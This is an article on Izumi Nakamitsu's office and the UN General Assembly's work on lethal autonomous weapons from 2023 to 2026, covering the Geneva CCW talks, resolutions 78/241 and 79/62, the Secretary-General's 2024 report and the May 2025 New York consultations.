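# Izumi Nakamitsu and the UN General Assembly's work on lethal autonomous weapons, 2023–2026

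## Nakamitsu's office and the talks in Geneva up to 2023

Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese official, has been the United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs since 1 May 2017. She heads the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that serves disarmament meetings and drafts the Secretary-General's reports on disarmament. Her office's work includes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed LAWS in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. These talks had produced principles and reports, but no treaty, when the UN General Assembly in New York also took up the subject in late 2023.

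### The post and its limits

Nakamitsu came to disarmament from humanitarian and peacekeeping work. The *Journal of International Affairs*, which interviewed her for *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Global Peace and Security* (2019), lists field postings with the UN refugee agency in the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq, then senior jobs in the peacekeeping department and the UN Development Programme. She had little background in the technology. In an article from about 2018, ITU's *Making sure AI is harnessed for good*, she wrote that she "was not well-versed in the nuances of AI" when she started. (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

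UNODA describes its job as "substantive and organizational support" for the bodies where states set disarmament norms. These include the General Assembly and its First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. The office organises meetings and circulates documents. When the Assembly asks the Secretary-General for a report, UNODA collects governments' views and drafts it. The High Representative can also speak in public, brief the Security Council and urge governments to act.

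Nakamitsu cannot vote, negotiate a treaty or join one, because only states can. She made this distinction in her first speech on the subject, at a summit on artificial intelligence in Geneva on 7 June 2017. She left it to governments to settle the "acceptable degree of human control" over a weapon's lethal functions, and to judge whether they needed a treaty to secure it. The quotation comes from *Concern from the United Nations* (2017) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for such a treaty.

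### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The pilot of an ordinary armed drone watches a video feed and decides when to fire. An autonomous drone would search an area by itself, compare what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, and attack when the two match. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select targets and apply force to them without human intervention".

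The usual real-world example of autonomous weapons is the use of Turkish drones with considerable autonomy in Libya in 2020. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023) called this the only case that the UN had documented. The case is less certain than that suggests, because the drones' ability to attack without an operator does not show that they did so. According to Gadgets 360, a UN panel reported in March 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack may have taken place in Libya.

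States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a May 2025 briefing, Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the Geneva talks, said states disagreed about whether to include defensive systems that armies already own, what role a human operator must have, and whether to separate lethal from non-lethal weapons. On the operator's role, he asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has intervened, answered "probably not", and admitted that the line was hard to draw.

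The definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) determines which weapons a treaty would cover. In October 2019 China told the First Committee that LAWS were a concept for weapons that did not yet exist, and that states should settle the definition first. In the same debate, Cuba gave attack drones as an example of lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) reproduces both statements. Both governments favoured a binding treaty, but a ban on China's terms could exclude all existing weapons, while Cuba wanted rules for drones already in combat.

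Many proposals try to get round the problem with a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, singled out systems that target people and systems that apply force without meaningful human control. A drone that uses sensor data to pick out people and fire at them is therefore an obvious candidate for prohibition. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could instead be restricted. An army could keep it, but would have to limit its targets, the area it covers, how long it runs and how many times it may fire before a person steps in. The draft that in den Bosch presented contains limits of this sort. Whether a treaty should cover such a defensive system still depends on the definition.

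### Two forums with different rules

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to deal with conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework convention and, so far, five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol. The convention had 125 parties when the formal talks on LAWS began in 2017, and has 128 now. They include all the major military powers, which den Bosch considers an important difference from some other weapons treaties.

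The parties decide by consensus, so a single government's objection can block a text that all the others support. The rule applies to both the final outcome and the mandate, which sets out what negotiators may work on. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore keep talks on one from starting.

The General Assembly has 193 members and decides by majority vote, so no single state can block it. But its resolutions do not bind states the way a treaty does, even states that vote in favour. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, arrange consultations or convene a negotiating conference. It convened a conference on nuclear weapons in 2017, which Nakamitsu addressed that June, six weeks into her job. The conference produced a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

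### The Geneva talks, 2014–2023

The CCW parties began with informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, where governments could compare views. These meetings led the parties to set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), at the convention's Fifth Review Conference in 2016, one of the meetings they hold about every five years.

The parties planned the group's first week of talks for April 2017, moved it to August and then cancelled it because several states, most notably Brazil, had not paid their dues. The group finally met from 13 to 17 November 2017 under an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill. Eighty-six countries took part, according to *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025). They agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that states remain responsible for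 the weapons they deploy (Digital Watch, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*).

In 2018 the group recommended ten "possible guiding principles" and noted in its report that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. By 2019 the list had grown to eleven, and the CCW parties endorsed it at their annual meeting that November. The principles were the most concrete product of the first five years. Germany pointed out that the experts had never before recommended any action to the parties.

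The principles created no new legal obligations, and governments viewed them very differently. Finland called them "an excellent basis" for a practical outcome. Brazil said that the group's 2019 report had fallen short of its hopes for a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which by then counted 30 states in favour of a ban, dismissed further principles as "diplomatic treading water". Russia had called the talks "extremely premature and speculative" in 2018 but supported their continuation in 2019. Governments could therefore support the Geneva process without supporting a treaty, and the consensus rule allowed the two camps to keep meeting for years without resolving their disagreement.

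The review conference of December 2021 was the next chance to settle it. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the parties for "an ambitious plan" to restrict the use of certain types of autonomous weapons. Austria wanted a total ban. The United States was more reticent, and said such weapons might hit targets more precisely than humans do. Diplomats told reporters at the opening that too few states supported a treaty and that they expected Russia, among others, to oppose one. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, and the parties kept the GGE going.

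By May 2023 the group had agreed another report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) summarises its conclusion that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons. *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (Acheson, 2023), published by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), says that most delegations had wanted clear prohibitions and restrictions. It judges that the text "falls far short of what is needed". Acheson writes as a campaigner, but the complaint about substance seems fair, because the group had already stated in 2017 that existing law applies, and its main conclusion in 2023 was still about complying with that law.

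The parties went somewhat further at their annual meeting in late 2023. They told the GGE to agree on the building blocks of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (the mandate as quoted by in den Bosch), and to report to the next review conference at the end of 2026. It was the group's first three-year mandate. The word "instrument" can cover a treaty or a political declaration, so states on both sides could accept it.

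### What Nakamitsu said, 2017–2023

Nakamitsu first addressed autonomous weapons three weeks after taking office, in a letter of 22 May 2017 to Stop Killer Robots. Writing on behalf of Guterres, she expressed concern "that technological developments may outpace normative deliberations". In her Geneva speech that June, she added that the weapons might spread and that "unscrupulous actors with malicious intent" might seek them. In October, she told the First Committee that advances in artificial intelligence should spur formal talks in the CCW.

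UNODA lists remarks by Nakamitsu for the GGE's sessions of April and August 2018, but Anja Kaspersen, the director of the office's Geneva branch, delivered both. The message that opened the session of 25 March 2019 came from Guterres, and Møller read it out (*Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2019).

In her speeches of early 2019, Nakamitsu distinguished between the Secretary-General's view and her office's role. Guterres had declared in November 2018 that weapons with the discretion to take human lives were politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and that states should ban them. Nakamitsu repeated this in a video message to a symposium in Tokyo on 19 February and in a speech in Berlin on 15 March, attributing the position to him each time. She described her own office's role more modestly, telling the Berlin audience that it "stands ready to support the efforts of Member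 States" (Nakamitsu 2019, *Countering Challenges Affecting Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*). On new weapon technologies in general, she wanted states to consider a range of responses, from self-regulation by industry to "legally binding instruments, if required".

She was more direct about human control. In her December 2018 interview with the *Journal of International Affairs*, she saw "an emerging consensus" that humans must keep control over the use of force. She also defended the CCW, the Geneva forum, arguing that it was open to civil society and flexible enough to keep up with technology but still lacked political will. She returned to human control before the First Committee in October 2019 and October 2020. In the 2019 statement, she welcomed the guiding principles but said that "more work remains to be done". At a Stop Killer Robots event on 21 October 2019, she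 repeated Guterres's call for a ban and praised the campaigners for their "tireless efforts".

By 2023 Nakamitsu had dropped the "if required", at least from the position she presented for the UN. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2023)* (2023) records that she sent a video message on 23 February to a conference in Costa Rica, where Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. In the message she pointed out that nine years of attempts had produced no regulatory framework. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* reports that she and the ICRC president restated their institutions' "firm desire for a legally binding treaty". This is the clinic's paraphrase, and it describes what the UN wanted more than her personal opinion. On 6 March she also sent a video statement to the GGE.

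Autonomous weapons were one of many issues Nakamitsu handled. When she opened the First Committee's session on 2 October 2023, she spoke mostly about nuclear weapons. She also warned that the perils of weaponising new inventions "have perhaps never been as grave as they are now", according to the UN's summary, *With Peace and Security Architecture Imperilled, First Committee Must Spotlight Disarmament* (2023). In that summary, the Assembly's president, Dennis Francis, rather than Nakamitsu, mentions lethal autonomous weapons by name.

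### The Secretary-General's deadline

Pressure to move beyond Geneva had been building for a year. On 21 October 2022, 70 states, including France, Germany, Japan and Mexico, delivered a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee, raising serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns.

In July 2023, Guterres called on UN member states to adopt a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. He made the call in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper for member states. WILPF UK's *5 Reasons Why a Resolution at the UNGA is Vital for Progress* (2023) presents it as the result of long consultations and a follow-up to the statement by the 70 states. Combining prohibition with regulation is the two-tier approach, which is less sweeping than the ban he had demanded in 2018. The deadline was not binding,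 and the call went further than what the CCW parties agreed to later that year, since in den Bosch has said that a call for a legally binding instrument goes beyond the GGE's mandate.

Guterres repeated the demand in October 2023, this time with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. Their joint appeal urged states to act at once to preserve human control over the use of force. Spoljaric (2025) recalled in *Preserving human control over the use of force* that the two had asked world leaders to open negotiations on a new legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The First Committee was meeting in New York that month, and on 1 November it adopted by a large majority the draft that became resolution 78/241.

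## Resolution 78/241 and the Secretary-General's 2024 report

Austria submitted the draft on 11 October 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports 42 co-sponsors. That month, the *First Committee Monitor* (2023), a newsletter from WILPF's disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, listed sponsors from several regions, including Costa Rica, Germany, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. The Assembly had never before passed a resolution on autonomous weapons.

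Nakamitsu had spoken to the First Committee nine days earlier, as its general debate began. She urged delegates to stop lamenting the deadlock in disarmament bodies and find workable solutions, and she welcomed states' early support for parts of *A New Agenda for Peace*, the paper in which Guterres had set his 2026 deadline. Autonomous weapons do not appear in the UN's summary of her speech, but that month she addressed an organisation of national parliaments on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence in UNODA's *Izumi Nakamitsu's video message to the 147th Assembly of the Inter-Parliamentary Union* (2023), dated 24 October.

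### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) is two pages long. In the introductory paragraphs, the Assembly affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It accepts that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians" in some circumstances. The Assembly recognises Guterres's "efforts" in the New Agenda for Peace, but does not repeat his call for a treaty or his deadline.

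In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly stresses the "urgent need" to address the challenges and concerns that these weapons raise, "in particular through" the GGE in Geneva. The GGE keeps the leading role, though the wording does not exclude other forums. The sponsors had strengthened the references to the CCW during the drafting, as Türkiye's delegate acknowledged.

In paragraph 2 the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on how to deal with these concerns, and on the role of humans in the use of force. He is to submit a "substantive report reflecting the full range of views" to the next session, with the views in an annex. In paragraph 3 the Assembly also seeks views from international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. In paragraph 4 it adds an item on lethal autonomous weapons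 to the next session's provisional agenda.

The resolution started no negotiations. It does not call for a treaty, create a negotiating body or set a date for one.

### The two votes

On 1 November 2023, the First Committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs before voting on the whole draft. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December.

| | First Committee, 1 November | General Assembly, 22 December |
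|---|---|---|
| In favour | 164 | 152 |
| Against | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Abstaining | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 11: the same eight, plus Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan |
| Not voting | 16 | 26 |

Russia gave its reasons in the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). It called the GGE "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of undermining it. It also considered the text one-sided, arguing that autonomous weapons can be more efficient than human operators and make fewer errors. Russia opposed any treaty and any moratorium. It only abstained on the paragraph requesting the report, which no state voted against, but it voted against inviting civil society and industry to contribute and against the new agenda item. Russia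 seems to have objected less to a survey of governments than to giving the subject a lasting place in New York.

India said that a second process would duplicate the work in Geneva. It also objected to terms that states had not agreed on, such as "regional stability". Only India voted against the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. Its delegate did not explain that vote separately, but the paragraph omits the word "lethal", which India wanted to emphasise, and mentions human rights law.

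China abstained, although it told the committee it supported a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right". It feared that a new discussion in the Assembly would harm the Geneva talks, and complained that the draft confused "autonomous" with "lethal autonomous" weapons. Israel and Türkiye also warned against a parallel forum, and both considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Iran criticised the draft's undefined terms, its reference to human rights and its mention of a conference that had excluded some states. Belarus, Mali and Niger did not explain their votes.

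Human Rights Watch points out that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye have invested heavily in military AI. Those investments may well have influenced their votes, but the United States, another leading developer, voted in favour.

The United States voted for the resolution, but its delegate said that the time was not right to begin negotiating a treaty and rejected any process that would weaken the GGE's central role. Australia took the same position. South Korea, which also voted yes, warned against "an arbitrary deadline". Other supporters wanted much more. Egypt favoured the two-tier approach and blamed the lack of progress on states that believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. Pakistan wanted a new CCW protocol. South Africa voted for the resolution but abstained on the request for a report, partly because of the cost and partly because the CCW parties had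 already stated their views.

*164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, interpreted the result more boldly, as evidence of a widespread desire to move towards new international law. Many of the 164 states did want that, but the total doesn't measure support for a treaty, because the United States and Australia had voted for a consultation while opposing treaty negotiations.

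According to the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the yes vote fell from 164 in the committee to 152 in December mainly because 13 states that had voted yes did not vote the second time. Another 13 states missed both votes. Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention, while Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had missed the committee vote, voted yes. If the 13 absent supporters had voted yes again, the total would have risen to 165. One of them, Sierra Leone, had helped to put the draft forward, so the lower total does not show that support had fallen.

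### How UNODA gathered the replies

On 1 February 2024, Nakamitsu's office sent a formal diplomatic note to all member and observer states asking for their views. It also wrote to the organisations and other groups that the Assembly wanted to hear from. The office reproduced the replies it had received by 25 May and said it would post later ones on its website. The resulting report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024), is numbered A/79/88 and dated 1 July 2024. The summary and the Secretary-General's conclusions take up only about 15 of its 179 pages, and the annexes fill nearly all the rest.

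The contents list shows 75 submissions:

- 43 from individual states, including the State of Palestine
- 2 from groups of states
- 1 from the European Union
- 1 from the ICRC
- 28 from civil society, some of them written jointly by several organisations

The number of states depends on how one counts the joint replies. Counting the two groups, 60 states took part. Including every EU member and leaving out Palestine, an observer, gives 73 member states. The ICRC and civil society entries make up 29 non-state submissions, from a larger number of organisations. The contents list has no section for industry or scientists, although the Assembly had also asked for their views.

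Opponents of the resolution took part as well. Russia and India both replied, as did China and Israel, which had abstained.

Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, counts 91 replies, including the late ones, in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). It attributes 58 of them to states, groups of states and international organisations. Of those 58, it finds that 35 clearly support negotiating a treaty and 27 consider the CCW the preferable or an appropriate forum. The two positions can overlap, since a state may want a treaty and prefer to negotiate it within the CCW. Chile and Bulgaria, for example, both wanted a new CCW protocol.

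### Definitions and human control

UNODA's summary starts with the lack of an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. States disagreed about whether they needed one before negotiating. Several thought they could settle on a definition while drafting specific prohibitions. Several others wanted to exclude certain air and missile defence systems, because these are defensive and use deterministic algorithms, which always respond to the same input in the same way. These states said that armies had used such systems for decades without legal controversy.

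States also disagreed over the word "lethal". In its reply, as quoted by Automated Decision Research, Austria wrote that the word "finds no justification in international humanitarian law", which protects civilians from injury as well as death. China insisted on the word and warned that dropping it would complicate and delay the talks. Australia opposed Austria on the need for a treaty but also preferred the term without "lethal".

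Many states stressed that humans must keep control over the use of force. They said this requires an operator who knows enough about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law, and who can limit the targets, duration and area of an attack and switch the weapon off. A token human action that does not affect the choice of target would not count as control.

One of the main disagreements is whether the law already requires such control. Australia replied that humanitarian law contains "no express" requirement for it. Brazil, whose individual reply is not in the annex, found "an implicit requirement for meaningful human control" in the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity. If Brazil is right, a treaty would largely spell out an existing duty, whereas on Australia's view it would create a new one.

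### Concerns and claimed benefits

The section on concerns follows the categories in the resolution, and its legal part is the longest. Several states noted that a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already unlawful. They also doubted that machines could make the nuanced judgements the law demands, and worried that no one would be held responsible for unlawful attacks. States that join the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, but the reviews follow no common procedure and states need not publish the results. An unpredictable weapon would be even harder to review.

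Several states feared that leaders would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Other security concerns were that opposing machines might react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene, and that states could fit autonomous systems with nuclear weapons. States also listed hacking, malfunctions and biased algorithms as technical risks.

Several states considered it unethical in itself for a machine to decide to kill. Others thought that properly applying humanitarian law was the best answer to ethical concerns.

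The report covers the claimed benefits in a single paragraph, including greater precision, better protection of civilians, less danger to a state's own troops and more efficient use of labour. Autonomous weapons might also avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state or "moral, religious and ethical predisposition". Advocates of human control, by contrast, regard moral judgement as a reason to keep a person in charge.

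### What states wanted next

Many states supported the two-tier approach. They proposed prohibiting weapons that operate completely outside human control and weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for instance because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians or because no one can predict their effects. Several also wanted to prohibit systems designed to target people. For other autonomous weapons, states proposed operating limits, testing, training and legal reviews. Suggestions for the treaty itself included a technical annex that states would update regularly and a procedure for investigating violations.

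In their individual replies, states understood such a division differently. Austria wanted to prohibit systems with effects that cannot be "adequately explained, predicted or sufficiently controlled", and systems that target people in ways that violate human dignity. It wanted the treaty to draw on human rights law and criminal law too, because police and others might use the weapons outside armed conflict.

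China proposed dividing the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, according to Automated Decision Research's summary. States would prohibit the first kind, as they had prohibited blinding lasers in an earlier CCW protocol, and conclude a legal instrument on the second. China also warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence, and it wanted to keep decisions by consensus. The division sounds close to Austria's plan, but its effect would depend on which weapons counted as unacceptable, and the consensus rule would let any CCW party block agreement on that.

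Cuba called for the "urgent adoption" of a treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones, including drones. Canada said it was "unclear at this stage what gaps" a treaty would fill. Australia wanted states to agree on how existing law applies before pursuing anything new.

States also disagreed about where to discuss autonomous weapons. Many considered the GGE the appropriate forum, and several feared that parallel talks would fragment the work. Several others valued the Assembly because every UN member has a seat there. One suggestion was that the Assembly could begin negotiating a treaty.

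### How fair the summary is

In November 2023 the United States and Australia had both asked for a report that was "balanced and inclusive". The summary is inclusive in that it covers all the main points of Russia's speech against the resolution: that the weapons have military benefits, that existing law is adequate, that parallel forums are dangerous, and that humanitarian concerns alone cannot justify a ban.

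It is less informative about how many states held each view. UNODA named no states in the summary and gave no totals, using phrases such as "many States" and "the view was expressed" instead. It wrote "several States" both for those that called for treaty negotiations and for those that found existing law sufficient. Automated Decision Research's figures suggest that the first group was much larger. It counted 58 replies from states and organisations, 12 more than the report contains, but even if all 12 favoured a treaty, so did 23 of the 46 in the report. Supporters of a treaty therefore have some reason to complain that the wording hides their numbers, although the states that replied are not a representative sample of the UN's 193 members. Sceptics could object that the benefits get one paragraph and the concerns get 34.

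The vague wording probably made the summary easier for all sides to accept, but it leaves readers to find out from the annex who holds a view, or how many do.

### The Secretary-General's own conclusions

Unlike the rest of the report, the last six paragraphs state Guterres's own position, in the first person. That position binds no government. UNODA prepared the report, but these paragraphs do not express Nakamitsu's personal views.

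The Secretary-General repeats his 2018 demand for a ban on machines that can decide by themselves to kill people and renews his call for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that no human controls or oversees "and that cannot be used in compliance with" international humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Read literally, the "and" would limit the prohibition to weapons that meet both conditions, making it narrower than the ban in his preceding paragraph.

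Guterres also calls the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". He goes further than most of the governments that replied. Automated Decision Research found that only 12 of the 58 submissions included a call to prohibit systems that target people.

He presents these demands as a response to "widespread recognition" that human control is essential. That is broadly true of the replies, but it omits the objection, recorded earlier in the report, that a single standard of human control would be inappropriate. The conclusions also leave out the claimed benefits. The replies do not seem to have changed his mind. Automated Decision Research correctly predicted, before seeing the report, that he would repeat the call for a treaty.

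His practical recommendations were more cautious. He asked the CCW parties to complete the GGE's mandate as soon as possible and urged other states to attend as observers or join the convention. He encouraged the Assembly to continue its own discussion while following the Geneva talks, and suggested that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the report. The Assembly took up that suggestion in resolution 79/62, which it adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024).

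## The May 2025 consultations in New York and the dispute over the forum

Austria had again introduced the draft, this time with the 26 co-sponsors listed in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The First Committee approved it on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, four weeks before the full Assembly voted.

In December, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. India, which had opposed the 2023 resolution, abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). China, Iran and Israel abstained again. Six eastern European countries also abstained: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. In *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, Minor (2024) suggests that worries about armed conflict may explain the geography of some abstentions.

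### What the Assembly agreed to

The Assembly decided to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. All member and observer states could take part, along with international organisations, the ICRC, scientists, industry and campaign groups. Participants were to discuss the Secretary-General's report and improve states' understanding of the issues, but they had no mandate to negotiate.

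The resolution also tied the meeting to the GGE in Geneva, requiring "full complementarity" with the group and support for its mandate. The Assembly invited the GGE's chair to brief the meeting, which was to follow a GGE session if possible. It encouraged states outside the CCW to join the convention or observe the group's work, and urged the GGE to finish, preferably by the end of 2025. Delegates in New York could therefore take up matters that the GGE had not discussed in detail, but they had no authority to rewrite its draft or start their own.

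These limits resulted from a compromise. Minor, who writes for the campaign group Article 36, attributes the two-day limit to "a concerted push" by states that opposed talks outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch says a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, but Alexander Kmentt, who heads disarmament at Austria's foreign ministry and was a key figure in the drafting, described similar shortcomings. He regretted that the resolution allowed only two days and did not focus more explicitly on regulation, according to Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Others had hoped for a more formal step towards negotiations.

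The sponsors could probably have passed a stronger text by majority vote, but they seem to have preferred broad support. The United States neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

Despite the concessions, Russia voted against every paragraph on the consultations, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) accused the sponsors of launching a parallel track "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". A year earlier, when the Assembly was requesting a report rather than planning a meeting, Russia had only abstained. India abstained and gave a milder reason, arguing in *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2024) that the GGE was already dealing with "the full range of challenges and concerns".

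### Nakamitsu's part

The March 2025 programme listed Nakamitsu to open the meeting, but her deputy, Adedeji Ebo, gave the welcome when it began on 12 May. UNODA lists his welcoming remarks as "on behalf of" the High Representative and his closing remarks under his own title only, so only the welcome was given in her name.

UNODA lists Nakamitsu as opening another conference on 12 May, on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The scheduling clash probably explains why Ebo stood in for her.

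Nakamitsu's office organised the consultations. It sent the invitations, registered campaign groups and circulated the programme, and one of its officials, René Holbach, introduced the Secretary-General's report. Guterres delivered the political message in a video, repeating his demand for a ban and a treaty by 2026. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, he said that efforts around the world, including those within the CCW, were "moving us in the right direction". He did not ask states to abandon the talks in Geneva.

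Nakamitsu gave her views to UN News the following month. In *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, Lennon quotes her as saying that Guterres had always found it morally repugnant to let machines decide to take human life. She said international law should ban this and added, "That's the United Nations position." She had also presented the call for a ban as the position of Guterres and the UN in 2019.

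She also said there was "an emerging agreement that weapon systems that are fully autonomous should be prohibited". This went further than her 2018 remark about an emerging consensus on human control, since states can agree that control matters without agreeing to prohibit anything. Her claim has some support, as more than 120 countries favour negotiating a treaty with prohibitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). But states had not agreed on which weapons count as autonomous, and Russia opposed any treaty. In the same article, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that "we're not anywhere close to negotiating a text".

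Nakamitsu also spoke about responsibility, which had worried several states in their replies to the Secretary-General. "When it comes to war, someone has to be held accountable," she said.

None of these remarks concerns the choice between New York and Geneva. According to Austria (2025), Nakamitsu also joined a high-level panel at Austria's April 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, but this does not show that she wanted to move the negotiations out of Geneva. She had defended the CCW as a forum in 2018 and did not withdraw that view in her recorded comments from 2025.

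### The meeting of 12–13 May

According to Human Rights Watch, officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen that had not joined the CCW. After the opening speeches, in den Bosch briefed the meeting on the GGE's work, and 21 states then spoke individually, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel.

The discussion then moved to the five kinds of concern the Assembly had named in its resolutions. The table draws on the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The Holy See, an observer, is counted as a state.

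| Session | Where the invited experts came from | States that spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Law | UN human rights office; Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 9 |
| Humanitarian effects | UN humanitarian office; ICRC | 9 |
| Security | UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR); UN Office on Drugs and Crime | 15 |
| Technology | A French computing institute's branch in Chile; UNIDIR | 8 |
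| Ethics | Liverpool John Moores University; Chinese Academy of Science | 10 |

The GGE works mainly on humanitarian law. In New York, several states turned to human rights law, which applies to policing and border control as well as to war. Algeria said that autonomous weapons challenge the right to life by "removing human judgement from lethal force decisions", and El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns. Austria also raised criminal law. A conviction usually requires proof of knowledge or intent, which is difficult to establish if the operator could not foresee what the machine would do. Austria added that people might deliberately use such weapons to spread the blame.

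Austria also asked which human rights problems would be solved, and which would need further rules, if the CCW talks in Geneva produced a two-tier treaty with thorough weapons reviews. A few delegations argued during the consultations that new law was unnecessary and that states need only implement humanitarian law faithfully, according to Acheson (2025), in *It’s Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*.

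Much of the debate on humanitarian effects was familiar from Geneva. Austria doubted that a machine could reliably recognise a fighter who is wounded or surrendering, because a person's legal status depends on context and can change within moments. It also raised the less familiar subjects of autonomous weapons' psychological effect on soldiers, civilians and aid workers, and their possible damage to the environment, for instance at sea, where few people would notice it.

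The session on security drew the most states, and Austria said the GGE had not discussed the subject much. Many governments, particularly from the Global South, returned to the fear that armed groups would soon acquire autonomous weapons. Austria asked whether export controls would be enough to keep the weapons from criminals and terrorists, or whether states had to build in limits during development.

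Participants disagreed about how to deal with biased algorithms, which might misidentify some groups of people more often than others. UNIDIR suggested using larger and more inclusive datasets, or asking companies to correct their systems. Acheson objects that expanding the datasets would give armies and police even more data about people who never agreed to it. Better data may reduce errors, but it wouldn't resolve the objections to collecting the data or to targeting people at all.

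Austria also raised the concern that a weapon that keeps learning may change how it operates after a state has tested it and found it lawful. Austria wanted states to decide when such a weapon needs a new legal review and how much it may learn while in use. It said states had not discussed these questions enough.

Austria argued on ethical grounds that a weapon that picks out people from sensor data reduces them to objects. Better technology could not remove this objection, because it would apply even if the weapon never hit the wrong person. But Austria's proposed prohibition covers only targeting that violates human dignity, which leaves open whether some systems could target people acceptably. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit all systems designed to target people.

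In the last session before the closing, governments described the conferences they had held on autonomous weapons. Austria said that more than 1,000 people from 144 states and many organisations had attended its meeting in Vienna, and that 40 states had endorsed the conference summary.

The consultations produced no agreed text, and the Assembly had not asked for one. Their formal product is the set of statements UNODA published. The Assembly had already put autonomous weapons on the agenda for its next session, that autumn.

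### New York or Geneva

Supporters of the General Assembly first argued that it has a wider membership than the CCW. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the meeting that all UN members should help shape the rules, "regardless of size or technological capability". At least 65 UN members are not party to the CCW. Minor points out that many Caribbean and Pacific states have no representation in Geneva or have not joined the convention.

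In den Bosch replied that states outside the CCW were "most welcome" to observe the GGE, or better still to join the convention. But observers cannot take part in the parties' decisions, and the offer is of little use to a government with no diplomats in Geneva.

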